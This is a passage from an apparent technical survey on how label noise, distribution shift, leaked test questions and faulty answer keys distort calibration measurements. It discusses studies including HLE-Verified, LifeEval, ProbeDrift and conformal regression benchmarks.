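A noise rate measured on one population can also be wrong for another. Suppose an audit of sharp two-class X-rays finds that 10% of the labels are wrong, but a second hospital has blurrier images and 20% wrong labels. In a bin with a true accuracy of 0.95, the observed accuracy at the second hospital is 0.77, and a correction based on the old rate raises it only to 0.84. A calibrated model would still look overconfident by 11 points. In a bin with a true accuracy of 0.60, it would look overconfident by only 2.5 points. The remaining error depends on accuracy, so the correction does not remove the interaction between noise and shift.

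Correcting with the old rate is still better here than not correcting, which would leave an error of 18 points in the first bin. Penso likewise found that a wide range of incorrect noise rates gave better results than ignoring the noise. But the old rate loses this advantage if the new labels are much cleaner than the old ones. If only 2% of the new labels were wrong, the correction would estimate an accuracy of 100% in the first bin, and the fitted temperature would make the model overconfident.

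A noise matrix transfers better than a single rate when only the class frequencies change. For example, suppose annotators miss 30% of tumours and report a tumour in 2% of healthy patients. If 10% of patients have a tumour, 4.8% of the labels are wrong, but if 50% have one, 16% of the labels are wrong. The two class-specific rates are the same in both cases, so the matrix version of the correction still works. It fails if the images become harder to read, because the class-specific rates change.

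### Estimating error rates from several annotators

If several people label the same cases, their pattern of agreement can reveal how often each of them is wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, from October 2026, uses this for yes-or-no questions. Each annotator has two rates: r₀, the chance of recording "yes" when the true answer is no, and r₁, the chance of recording "yes" when it is yes. The method codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and replaces each label with

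(label − r₀) / (r₁ − r₀).

For an annotator with r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.8, a "yes" becomes 1.29 and a "no" becomes −0.14. These values average 1 over the true positives and 0 over the true negatives. The method then averages the corrected labels in each bin and compares them with the mean predicted probability, as in the ordinary ECE.

Estimating the annotators' error rates requires at least three annotators whose mistakes are independent given the true answer. Two are enough if the cases can be split into groups that have different shares of positives but the same error rates. Either way, one must also assume that the annotators do better than chance, because swapping "yes" and "no" throughout would explain the votes equally well.

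In tests on four tabular datasets with simulated annotators, the correction usually helped a lot. On US mortgage records, the average ECE was 6.4% before recalibration. Replacing each bin's predictions with its average raw label raised the ECE to 11.4%, while using corrected labels lowered it to 0.8%. But on a medical expenses dataset, temperature scaling with corrected labels worsened the ECE from 10.7% to 12.1%. Even when corrected labels provide the right target, adjusting a single temperature may not be enough to match it.

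On the animal and vehicle photographs, the correction improved calibration against the original labels but raised the ECE against the average annotator to 4.3%. A developer who trusted the raw votes would therefore have rejected the better model.

Borrowed error rates cause bias here too. For the annotator above, if either rate is off by 0.05, the estimated ECE can be off by as much as 0.05/0.7, or about 7 percentage points, however many cases the developer collects. Unlike a one-off audit, this method lets the developer estimate the rates again on the new population without correct labels, provided several people label the same cases there.

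Blurry images cause problems for this solution too. If all the annotators struggle with the same images, their mistakes coincide, and the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. The method also assumes that, among images with the same true label, error rates do not vary with the model's predicted probability. This assumption fails even without a shift if blurry images get intermediate probabilities and more wrong labels.

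### Giving less weight to contradicted labels

A third approach does not need a noise rate. *LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's predictions to decide how much to trust each calibration label. If the model gives "yes" a 95% probability but the label is "no", the label is suspicious. The method computes each example's log loss and gives the example a weight between 0.05 and 1, with lower weights for higher losses. It then uses these weights to fit a non-decreasing curve that maps the model's raw probabilities to calibrated ones.

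As a safeguard, a second version starts to move back towards the raw probabilities when more than 29% of the labels contradict the model's yes-or-no decisions, and from 41% it returns them unchanged.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on nine tabular tasks, with noise in the training and calibration labels but not in the test labels. Averaged over noise rates from 10% to 40%, the ECE of a random forest was 0.188 without calibration, 0.147 with an unweighted curve and 0.113 with the weighted one. A curve fitted to correct labels reached 0.057. Weighting cut the ECE from 0.197 to 0.074 at 20% noise, but raised it from 0.185 to 0.198 at 40%.

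The method doesn't need a noise rate that carries over to a new population, but it needs the model to be mostly right there, and a shift can make the model confidently wrong. In an extreme case, the model gives every example a 95% probability of "yes", 60% of the true answers are "yes", and every calibration label is correct. The published formula gives the "yes" labels a weight of 0.5 and the "no" labels a weight of 0.05, so the weighted share of "yes" is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or 94%. The method has discounted the correct "no" labels, which showed that the model was overconfident. The safeguard doesn't help, since it returns nearly the raw 95%.

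The same calibration data could come from a model whose 95% is accurate, if about 39% of the labels had been flipped. In that case the method's answer would be nearly right. The predictions and recorded labels are identical in both situations, so only outside evidence, such as an expert's check of some contradicted labels, can distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues did not test noise and shift together. They suggest that their weights could be combined with weights that correct for a shift, but leave how to do so safely to future work.

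### Wrong labels and ambiguous cases

Corrections for label noise assume that each case has one right answer. A developer might treat the three "palace" votes in the earlier church example as errors. With ε = 0.3 and two classes, the bin formula would then turn 70% agreement into (0.7 − 0.3)/0.4 = 100%, which removes real uncertainty if the photograph is ambiguous.

Using the majority vote has the same effect. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* shows this with simulated data in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of examples. Fitting a temperature to the majority votes lowered the ECE against those votes from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against the label of a randomly chosen annotator from 6.3% to 9.6%.

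A simple remedy, if the individual annotations still exist, is to fit the temperature to one randomly chosen annotation per example instead of the majority vote. This reduced the ECE against a random annotator from 4.3% to 1.5% on photographs with about 51 annotations each, and from 10.6% to 2.8% on a set of sentence pairs. Individual labels that deviate from the majority improve calibration when the disagreement is genuine, but harm it when the labels are wrong.

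Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects in training. For each image and each digit from 0 to 9, their annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers then trained models on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the full distribution of answers. Comparing the first two shows the effect of changing the main label, and comparing the last two shows the effect of keeping the annotators' uncertainty. Training on the full distribution mainly improved calibration on difficult images.

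The majority label changed for about 3% of the MNIST images, but for about 33% of the images in a set of computer-generated ambiguous digits. A relabelling rate measured on one population can therefore be far too low for another. The mix of errors and ambiguity can also change. If a hospital starts to receive more scans on which experts disagree, a noise correction tuned on clear scans will treat that disagreement as error and make the model overconfident on the cases that most need a second opinion.

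## Language models: wrong answer keys, leaked questions and new tasks

An image classifier computes a probability for every class, so each answer comes with a confidence. A language model that writes free-form answers has no fixed list of classes, so testers often ask it to state its confidence as a number. Three problems complicate tests of these numbers: the answer key may contain errors, the questions may have leaked into the training data, and people use the models on tasks the test doesn't cover.

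### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions on over a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compared the answer with the key and extracted the confidence.

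From these pairs they computed a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It differs from the ECE in squaring each bin's gap before averaging and taking the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (acc(b) − conf(b))² ).

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. For the 1,000 invented answers in the first section, the ECE was 0.065 and the RMS error would be 0.067.

The first results on HLE were very poor. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%, about what a model would get by stating 92% confidence every time. Part of the calibration error comes from how the test works. For example, the grading instructions count a missing confidence as 100%. If a model left out its confidence on 5% of the questions, got them all wrong, and was perfectly calibrated on the rest, its RMS error could still be √0.05, or about 22%.

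The choice of questions matters more, because contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed on it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 800 right, only the 200 it got wrong can enter the exam. On those, its confidence is 80% but its accuracy is zero. This selection is a distribution shift that makes a calibrated model look overconfident by 80 percentage points.

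This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the tested models weren't used to select the questions. The four main screening models had calibration errors of 83% to 89%, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which weren't used for screening, had errors of 73% and 80% on the text-only questions. However, different models often fail on the same questions, so the selection probably lowered the accuracy of these two as well.

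### Repairing the answer key

HLE's reviewers did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After later audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba then reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, with five attempts per question. The table gives results for three models, in percent. The "revised subset" contains only items whose question or answer changed, because correcting an explanation does not affect the score.

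| Model | Accuracy, full set | Calibration error, full set | Accuracy, revised subset | Calibration error, revised subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |

Calibration error on the full set fell by 7 to 10 points for all seven models compared, almost entirely because measured accuracy rose. Mean confidence on the full set hardly changed, although it rose by about 2 to 11 points on questions whose wording had been faulty.

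The two-class formula for wrong test labels doesn't quite fit here, because a wrong free-form answer rarely matches a wrong answer key. If a share ε of the keys is wrong and the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is about a(1−ε). The measured gap is too high by εa, so the model always looks more overconfident than it is. This bias grows with accuracy. If 23% of the keys are wrong, measured accuracy is about 10 points too low for a model with a true accuracy of 43%, and 18 points too low for one with a true accuracy of 80%. Newer models are more accurate than those in the table, so wrong keys distort their results more.

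Taken at face value, the repairs account for a fifth of GPT-5.2's calibration error (9 of 45 points) and an eighth of Gemini 3 Pro's, so most of the measured overconfidence remains.

One reason to doubt this split is that model answers influenced the repairs. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times, and extreme disagreement with the key could lead experts to review the question again. A model could then draft corrections after reading earlier model answers. Human experts made the final decisions, and the team did not treat agreement among models as proof. Still, this process is likely to miss errors that the models share with the key, and it may replace a correct but obscure answer with a popular wrong one. Both mistakes make models look more accurate and better calibrated than they are.

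GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised subset and 10 on the full set, so the subset is about a quarter of the full set. By a rough calculation, if one repair in ten had wrongly adopted GPT-5.2's answer, its accuracy on the full set would be about 2.6 points too high, and the faulty key would explain about 6 points of calibration error instead of 9. The disagreement rate gives a similar figure. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, and equally often whether or not the model was right, GPT-5.2's true accuracy would be 0.334/0.846, or 39%, which is 6 points above the original score. The faulty key therefore probably caused some of the measured overconfidence, but less than half of it.

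The numbers for the revised subset need more caution, since items could enter it partly because models disagreed with the key. That selection by itself makes the original accuracy low, so the fall from 63% to 28% overstates what repairs would do for a random sample of questions. There is no sign that the team favoured Alibaba's own model. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points of accuracy on the full set, and the other six models gained between 7.8 and 11.5.

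If many of the 689 uncertain items have wrong keys, faulty keys explain more of the remaining overconfidence. Dropping these items would leave only the accepted and revised ones, which have a cleaner key but a different mix of subjects. Zhai and colleagues revised questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle the answer more reliably. Faulty or doubtful questions in the humanities and engineering mostly stayed uncertain.

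The same concern applies to HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that Phan and colleagues plan to update regularly with new questions and in response to feedback. A lower calibration error on HLE-Rolling could come from a better answer key or from different questions.

### Leaked questions

Training on test questions raises a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. In *PaCoST*, Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024) trained two small language models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from a dataset newer than the models. They then gave each model the original questions and reworded versions, and measured the probability it assigned to its own answer being correct. Both models were significantly more confident on the original wording. The difference was not significant for questions outside the training set, or for either model before this training.

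The extra confidence does not necessarily cause a calibration error, because memorised answers usually match the key. The following table shows a hypothetical model that is overconfident on new questions but has memorised the key for leaked ones, including the key's mistakes.

| Test questions | Mean confidence | Measured accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, correct key | 0.85 | 0.60 | +0.25 |
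| New, 20% of keys wrong | 0.85 | 0.48 | +0.37 |
| Leaked, correct key | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Leaked, 20% of keys wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

When the answer key is correct, the leaked test accurately shows that the model is calibrated on those questions. But the model is overconfident by 25 points on new questions, and this can't be seen from the leaked test.

In the last row, even the result for the leaked questions is wrong. A fifth of the memorised answers are incorrect, so the true accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and the model is overconfident by 19 points. Correcting the answer key would therefore make this model look worse. The interaction contrast is 0 − 0.37 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.12, because the wrong keys raise the gap on new questions but not on leaked ones.

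The opposite happened on HLE, where the repairs made every model look better. GPT-5.2's answers matched the original key on only 14% of the revised subset, so it could have repeated memorised mistakes on at most that share of the questions. Questions whose original answers were correct may still have leaked.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to look for leakage without seeing the training data. Several copies of a model each delete parts of a question, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant text. Another copy answers from the combined result. In the control condition, a single copy passes the full question to the answering copy. Without leakage, the damaged versions should not consistently produce better answers than the full question, yet they did for multiple models. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments trigger recall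 of memorized test material. Several rewrites might also complement each other and make a question easier. The paper's derivation allows for this effect but assumes it is small. Each comparison used 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The audit also measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show how leakage changed the models' confidence.

### Removing leaked knowledge from LifeEval

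*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) studied leakage and stated confidence together. Its LifeEval test gives a person's sex and minimum age, such as a man who has lived to at least 25, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for any guess, so the test doesn't need individual outcomes as an answer key.

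The life tables are public, and models may have learned them. Michael and colleagues looked for signs of this in 8,261 responses from 11 models:

1. They searched the written reasoning for terms related to the tables. This flagged 6,244 responses, or 76%, many of which mentioned life tables only in general terms.
2. They had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each response showed knowledge of specific table values. It found strong evidence in 1,846 responses, weak evidence in 2,225 and none in 4,188.

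They then recomputed calibration on the 4,188 responses without evidence. Overconfidence persisted and was still greatest on the hardest questions. The average ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.133 for the six chat models and rose from 0.037 to 0.044 for the five reasoning models. The table shows five of the eleven models. "Score" is the average true probability that the guess falls within the stated range.

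| Model | Strong evidence | Responses with no evidence | Score, all | Score, no evidence | ECE, all | ECE, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0% | 731 | 53.0% | 52.7% | 0.267 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 706 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.5% | 238 | 53.5% | 66.3% | 0.185 | 0.093 |
| o3 | 50.1% | 36 | 54.2% | 42.1% | 0.029 | 0.050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 35 | 53.8% | 42.9% | 0.025 | 0.029 |

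The screen removed few responses from Claude Haiku 3 and GPT-4o, so their results stayed the same, as expected. For Llama, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it also changed the difficulty of the test. The best possible score on all the questions is 56.8%, so Llama's 66.3% shows that its remaining questions were easier. That could explain why its ECE halved, since models were less overconfident on easy questions. The questions left for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were probably harder. Removing leaked knowledge therefore introduced a distribution shift, and the averages don't separate their effects on calibration. A fairer comparison would match the responses by question.

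The screen also depends on what a model writes down, so the judge would find no evidence if a model used a memorised value without mentioning it. The leaked material here is a public source, not the test questions with their answers. Someone who knows the life tables can answer new questions about life expectancy, so some of the knowledge that the screen removed would be useful outside the test.

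### Moving to a new task

Even without leakage, a model's calibration on one task is a poor guide to its calibration on another. Michael and colleagues gave the same models several other tests. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points, with a mean confidence of 86% and an accuracy of 36%. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, it was underconfident by 14 points, with a confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 93%.

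Difficulty has a similar effect within a single test. When models in LifeEval had to give a guess within one year of the truth, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence was higher on the easier task, but it rose less than the true probability did. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would show a signed gap of only 7 points, because underconfidence on the easy questions would partly offset overconfidence on the hard ones.

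Researchers have also trained probes to avoid relying on a language model's stated confidence. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* to see how well they transfer. Their framework, ProbeDrift, keeps the test data fixed and trains the probe in five settings meant to be progressively further from it.

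The score measures how well each probe ranks answers from least to most reliable. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance and a negative score is worse than chance. The table gives the results for one probe design on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The last row is a baseline that needs no training, the probability the model gave its own output.

| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
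|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, from the same and other tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probe beat the baseline only when its training data came from the test dataset. For long answers, it was little better than chance in every other setting. A test on familiar data can also hide bad design choices. This probe used the network's middle layer. A similar probe on the final layer did nearly as well on the familiar dataset, scoring 0.54, but scored −0.14 after training on a different task.

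Stacey and colleagues built a hybrid that relies less on the probe and more on the model's output probabilities when an input is far from the training data. For short answers, it scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.57 after training on a different task. It did not help with long answers, where the output probabilities were uninformative too.

Since no single method works everywhere, a developer may want to compare methods on one system and use the best one on another. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, tested when that works for models that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. They ranked 27 uncertainty methods by how well each separated correct clicks from incorrect ones, for four models with downloadable weights on four datasets. They then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical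 and 0 when they are unrelated.

The rankings were most similar when the model stayed the same and only the dataset changed, with a correlation of up to 0.969. The average correlation was 0.705 over all 120 pairs of model-dataset combinations. But between an open model and commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the correlation was only 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.37. Many of the methods can't be used on the commercial models because their interfaces don't expose internal activations or output probabilities.

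This drop can't be attributed to the interface alone, because the comparison also changes the model. It also covers only the eight methods that work on both sides, which makes each correlation much less precise. Rankings also transferred poorly among the commercial models, with an average correlation of 0.13, even though all of them had the same restricted set of methods. On one dataset, for instance, stated confidence separated right from wrong clicks almost perfectly for Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly better than chance for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

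A method can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Adding 30 points to every confidence, for example, changes the calibration but not the order of the answers. Kumar and colleagues found that some methods that ranked errors well had an ECE above 0.40 on a difficult dataset, even after recalibration. A method that still ranks errors well on a new task may therefore need new calibration data from that task.

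### A calibration score when all three problems occur

The effects of wrong keys and leaked questions on the measured gap can cancel out. In the invented example above, wrong keys raise the gap on new questions from 0.25 to 0.37, while leaked questions have a measured gap of 0. If a third of the test has leaked and a fifth of the keys are wrong throughout the test, the measured gap is two thirds of 0.37, or 0.25, which matches the true gap on new questions only by coincidence. Deleting the leaked questions without correcting the keys would raise the measured gap to 0.37. On a harder task, where the model's confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.40, the true gap is 0.40.

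A single calibration score depends on the answer key, the set of questions and whatever the model has memorised about them. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions for HLE, which can help separate these influences. If the private questions are equally difficult and have the same rate of wrong keys, a smaller calibration gap on the public set suggests leakage. This comparison does not measure how many keys are wrong in both sets or predict how the model will do on another task.

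Another option is to recalibrate without an answer key. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) generate two answers to each question and record whether they agree. They then fit a non-decreasing curve that turns an existing confidence score into the expected rate of agreement. Across nine models and five tasks, the method substantially improved calibration against the correct answers. For a new task, it needs only questions, not labels.

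Errors in a calibration key don't affect the method, but it assumes that agreement tracks correctness. Zollo and colleagues show that the remaining calibration error is at most the error in predicting agreement plus the difference between agreement and accuracy at each confidence level. More calibration data reduces only the first term. If a model gives the same answer 90% of the time on a new task but is right 60% of the time, the method will leave it overconfident by about 30 percentage points. A memorised wrong answer can cause even greater overconfidence, because the model may repeat it every time.

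None of these studies deliberately varies two of the three problems and measures the effect on calibration. Stacey and colleagues come closest, because they changed both the source of the training labels and the task. They trained some probes on labels from AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether an answer is consistent with a reference, and others on a language model's judgments. They also used AlignScore as the standard in the test.

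For long answers to medical research questions, switching the training labels from AlignScore to the model's verdicts lowered the ranking score from 0.39 to −0.08 on the familiar dataset, but only from 0.19 to 0.13 after training on a different task. These drops of 0.47 and 0.06 give an interaction contrast of 0.41. For short answers the contrast is 0.04, so the effects of changing the labels and changing the training task are nearly additive.

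The new task had already halved the probe's ability to rank answers, so the different labels had less of it left to reduce. The large contrast for long answers therefore does not mean that different labels protect a probe against a new task. Neither source of labels is the truth, so the experiment compares two grading standards, not correct labels with noisy ones. Still, someone who had tested the labels only on the familiar dataset would have greatly overestimated the harm they did on the new task.

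## Experiments that vary more than one imperfection

To measure how two imperfections interact, an experiment needs four conditions: neither imperfection, each one alone, and both together. Studies of uncertainty estimates rarely include all four. Most change only the population, and their results are the baseline for judging experiments that combine imperfections.

### Shift alone

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. With weak distortion, the methods they compared had similarly low ECEs. With stronger distortion, the ECE of temperature scaling rose sharply, because the temperature had been fitted on clean images. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best. Under medium or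 strong distortion, a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the ordinary one, so the ensembles' size alone doesn't explain their advantage.

Shift alone can also change which method is best. Ovadia and colleagues tested stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each network weight, on handwritten digits. It had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but by far the best Brier score when the images were strongly rotated or displaced.

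A training choice that helps under shift may stop mattering after recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues trained classifiers in five ways and then applied several recalibration methods to each. Without recalibration, combining the two confidence-lowering methods described earlier halved the ECE under shift on two of the eight tasks, compared with standard training. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat standard training.

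The most detailed baseline for models that predict a number is *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026). It compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target coverage of 95%. It tested each method on a random split of the data, on a "soft" shift where the new population overlapped the old one, and on a "hard" shift. For concrete, the hard shift meant training on samples up to 28 days old and predicting the strength of older ones.

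On the random splits, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under hard shift, mean coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a range. The twelfth, a weighted form of conformal prediction, gave no range in 85% of cases on average. The table shows four of the 12 methods. Width is the average length of the ranges, as a share of the difference between the highest and lowest values in the dataset.

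| Method | Coverage, random split | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with conformal calibration | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Split conformal prediction | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| NGBoost, a method based on decision trees | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Coverage depended more on the type of hard shift than on the method. Mean coverage was 46% on the five datasets where models had to extrapolate and 81% on the other two, where the shifts were a new kind of engine fault and an air sensor's first winter.

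Models built from decision trees failed because they predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. In one test, the training buildings had glazing of up to 25% and the test buildings had 40%. Two tree-based methods predicted a heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. The tree-based methods' ranges contained the observed value for only 2% to 4% of these buildings. Conformal calibration couldn't help, because it set the width of the ranges using buildings on which the predictions were good. Gaussian processes avoid this failure by widening their ranges away from the training data, sometimes too much. On a dataset about ships, the ranges from one Gaussian process contained every observed value but were twice as wide as the span of recorded values.

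Tuning on the original population didn't solve the problem either. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method with a score that rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. Improvements on held-out data from the original population correlated with improvements on the random split (0.33) and under soft shift (0.40), but barely under hard shift (0.04). Individual results varied widely around these averages. For the conformal Gaussian process, the same type of tuning choice made the score 419% worse on the ship data and 60% better on the buildings data.

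### Flawed calibration data under shift

Two of these studies also changed the calibration data, so they contain combined experiments. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures unrelated to any of the eight tasks. The added photographs amounted to about 10% of the original calibration set, so the contamination δ was about 0.09.

For single models, the contaminated calibration sets gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones. On some tasks, however, they made calibration clearly worse on the original, unshifted population.

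This is a reversal in the ECE, but the underlying errors may still be additive, as in the earlier two-by-two example. The textures probably made the recalibrated models less confident, which would offset overconfidence under shift but cause underconfidence without it. Roschewitz and colleagues report the ECE and the Brier score, neither of which shows whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

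The textures often worsened calibration in ensembles of three models, even under shift. Averaging several models tends to lower confidence, so lowering it further may make the ensemble underconfident. A developer who tested the textures on a single model and then built an ensemble would have chosen the wrong calibration data.

Lawal and colleagues changed the calibration data in another way, using sensor readings from aircraft engines. Each engine contributes many readings, so if a developer picks calibration readings at random, most come from engines the model has already trained on. The model predicts these readings unusually well, which makes the calibration errors too small and the ranges too narrow. This resembles leakage, except that the close copies are in the calibration data instead of the test data. Setting aside whole engines for calibration avoids the problem.

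The table gives the coverage of split conformal prediction with both kinds of calibration data, for engines with the familiar fault and for engines that can also develop a new one.

| Test engines | Calibrated on whole engines | Calibrated on random readings |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar fault | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| New fault possible | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The contrast is 0.88 − 0.90 − 0.94 + 0.96 = 0, so the two effects add. Coverage is a signed measure, so this result can't come from errors cancelling inside an absolute value. However, the figures are rounded, and the true contrast could be up to two points above or below zero. The second row rests on five runs, too few for its six-point difference to be statistically significant. The new fault also lowered coverage by only two points, and small effects tend to add. The result can't be generalized to the extrapolation tests, where coverage fell much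 further.

### Label noise and shift in separate experiments

In *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images Under Domain Shift*, Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022) studied label noise and shift, the pair in the earlier two-by-two example. They used the same images for both, 50 slides of lymph node tissue from five Dutch clinics with three scanners. Their models classified small tiles of each slide as tumour or healthy tissue. For the stronger of two shifts, they trained on slides from three clinics that shared a scanner and tested on slides from two clinics with other scanners. Under this shift, the ECE of a single standard network rose from 0.018 to 0.038.

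For label noise, they used four sets of training labels. The original set left out tiles with only a little tumour. The second counted every tile with any tumour as a tumour tile. The third and fourth flipped the second set's labels with a probability of 25%, either everywhere or only for tumour tiles at the edge of a tumour. The table shows the results for the same kind of network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

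| Training labels | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 82.9% | 0.018 |
| Every tile with any tumour | 96.1% | 83.2% | 0.053 |
| Random flips everywhere | 95.6% | 83.8% | 0.268 |
| Flips at tumour edges | 96.8% | 78.8% | 0.047 |

Random flips hardly changed the accuracy but made the ECE about 15 times as large. Most of this calibration error must be underconfidence, because confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is right 95.6% of the time can be overconfident by at most 4.4 points on average. Flips at tumour edges reduced balanced accuracy the most but harmed calibration much less, so which noise is worse depends on the measure.

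Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that ensembling reduced calibration error under shift but not with larger amounts of label noise. They tested four methods with and without ensembling under two shifts. Ensembling lowered the ECE in five of the eight comparisons, by at most 0.0023, and raised it in the other three, by up to 0.0115. With random label flips, it raised the ECE in all four comparisons, by at most 0.0020. These differences are weak evidence that the best method depends on the imperfection, because they are very small and would be negligible next to an ECE of 0.27.

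The study also lacks the fourth condition, which combines noisy training labels with new scanners. Mehrtens and colleagues report results for the models trained on noisy labels only on the original test set, which came from the training clinics. If the increases in ECE added up, random flips and new scanners together would give an ECE of about 0.29. If the new scanners made the model overconfident, this would offset some of the underconfidence from the flips, and the ECE would be closer to 0.25. Scoring the existing models on slides from the other two clinics would measure the combined effect without any new training.

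### Noisy labels and unfamiliar images

An uncertainty score can also be used to flag inputs that don't belong to any of the model's classes, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested whether this detection still works when the classifier has learned from wrong labels. They trained 396 image classifiers on clean and noisy labels and tested 20 detectors on each, using images from outside its classes such as handwritten digits, food and satellite photographs.

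The experiments measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random foreign one. AUROC is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. It measures how well a score ranks images but not whether the score is calibrated.

The median AUROC fell by more than five points when 9% of the training labels were wrong. The table shows results for five detectors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each detector's rank among all 20 in brackets. Human annotators made the label errors in the third column, and the last column has random errors at the same rate.

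| Detector | Clean labels | 40% human errors | 40% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS: distance to the nearest class | 96.1 (1) | 86.7 (2) | 89.2 (1) |
| GRAM: unusual patterns among features | 94.5 (3) | 88.6 (1) | 88.0 (3) |
| MSP: the model's confidence | 91.3 (10) | 82.5 (18) | 80.1 (10) |
| ASH: score after removing weak activations | 88.3 (18) | 85.3 (5) | 75.5 (19) |
| GradNorm: size of the gradients | 86.2 (19) | 84.1 (7) | 72.9 (20) |

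GradNorm moved from 19th place to seventh with human errors and to last with random errors, so the noise rate alone doesn't determine which detectors do well. But the middle ranks are close together and each figure is the best result from 18 classifiers, so some of the movement may be due to chance. Detectors that measure distance from the training images held up best overall.

Confidence did worse because it hardly distinguishes the model's own mistakes from foreign images. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared only misclassified familiar images with foreign ones, the median AUROC for confidence was about 50%, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. The overall AUROC is a weighted average over correctly and incorrectly classified images. If the AUROC is 95% for correctly classified images and 50% for misclassified ones, a classifier with 95% accuracy has an overall AUROC of 92.8%.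 If label noise lowers its accuracy to 75%, the overall AUROC falls to 83.8%, although neither group has become harder to separate from foreign images.

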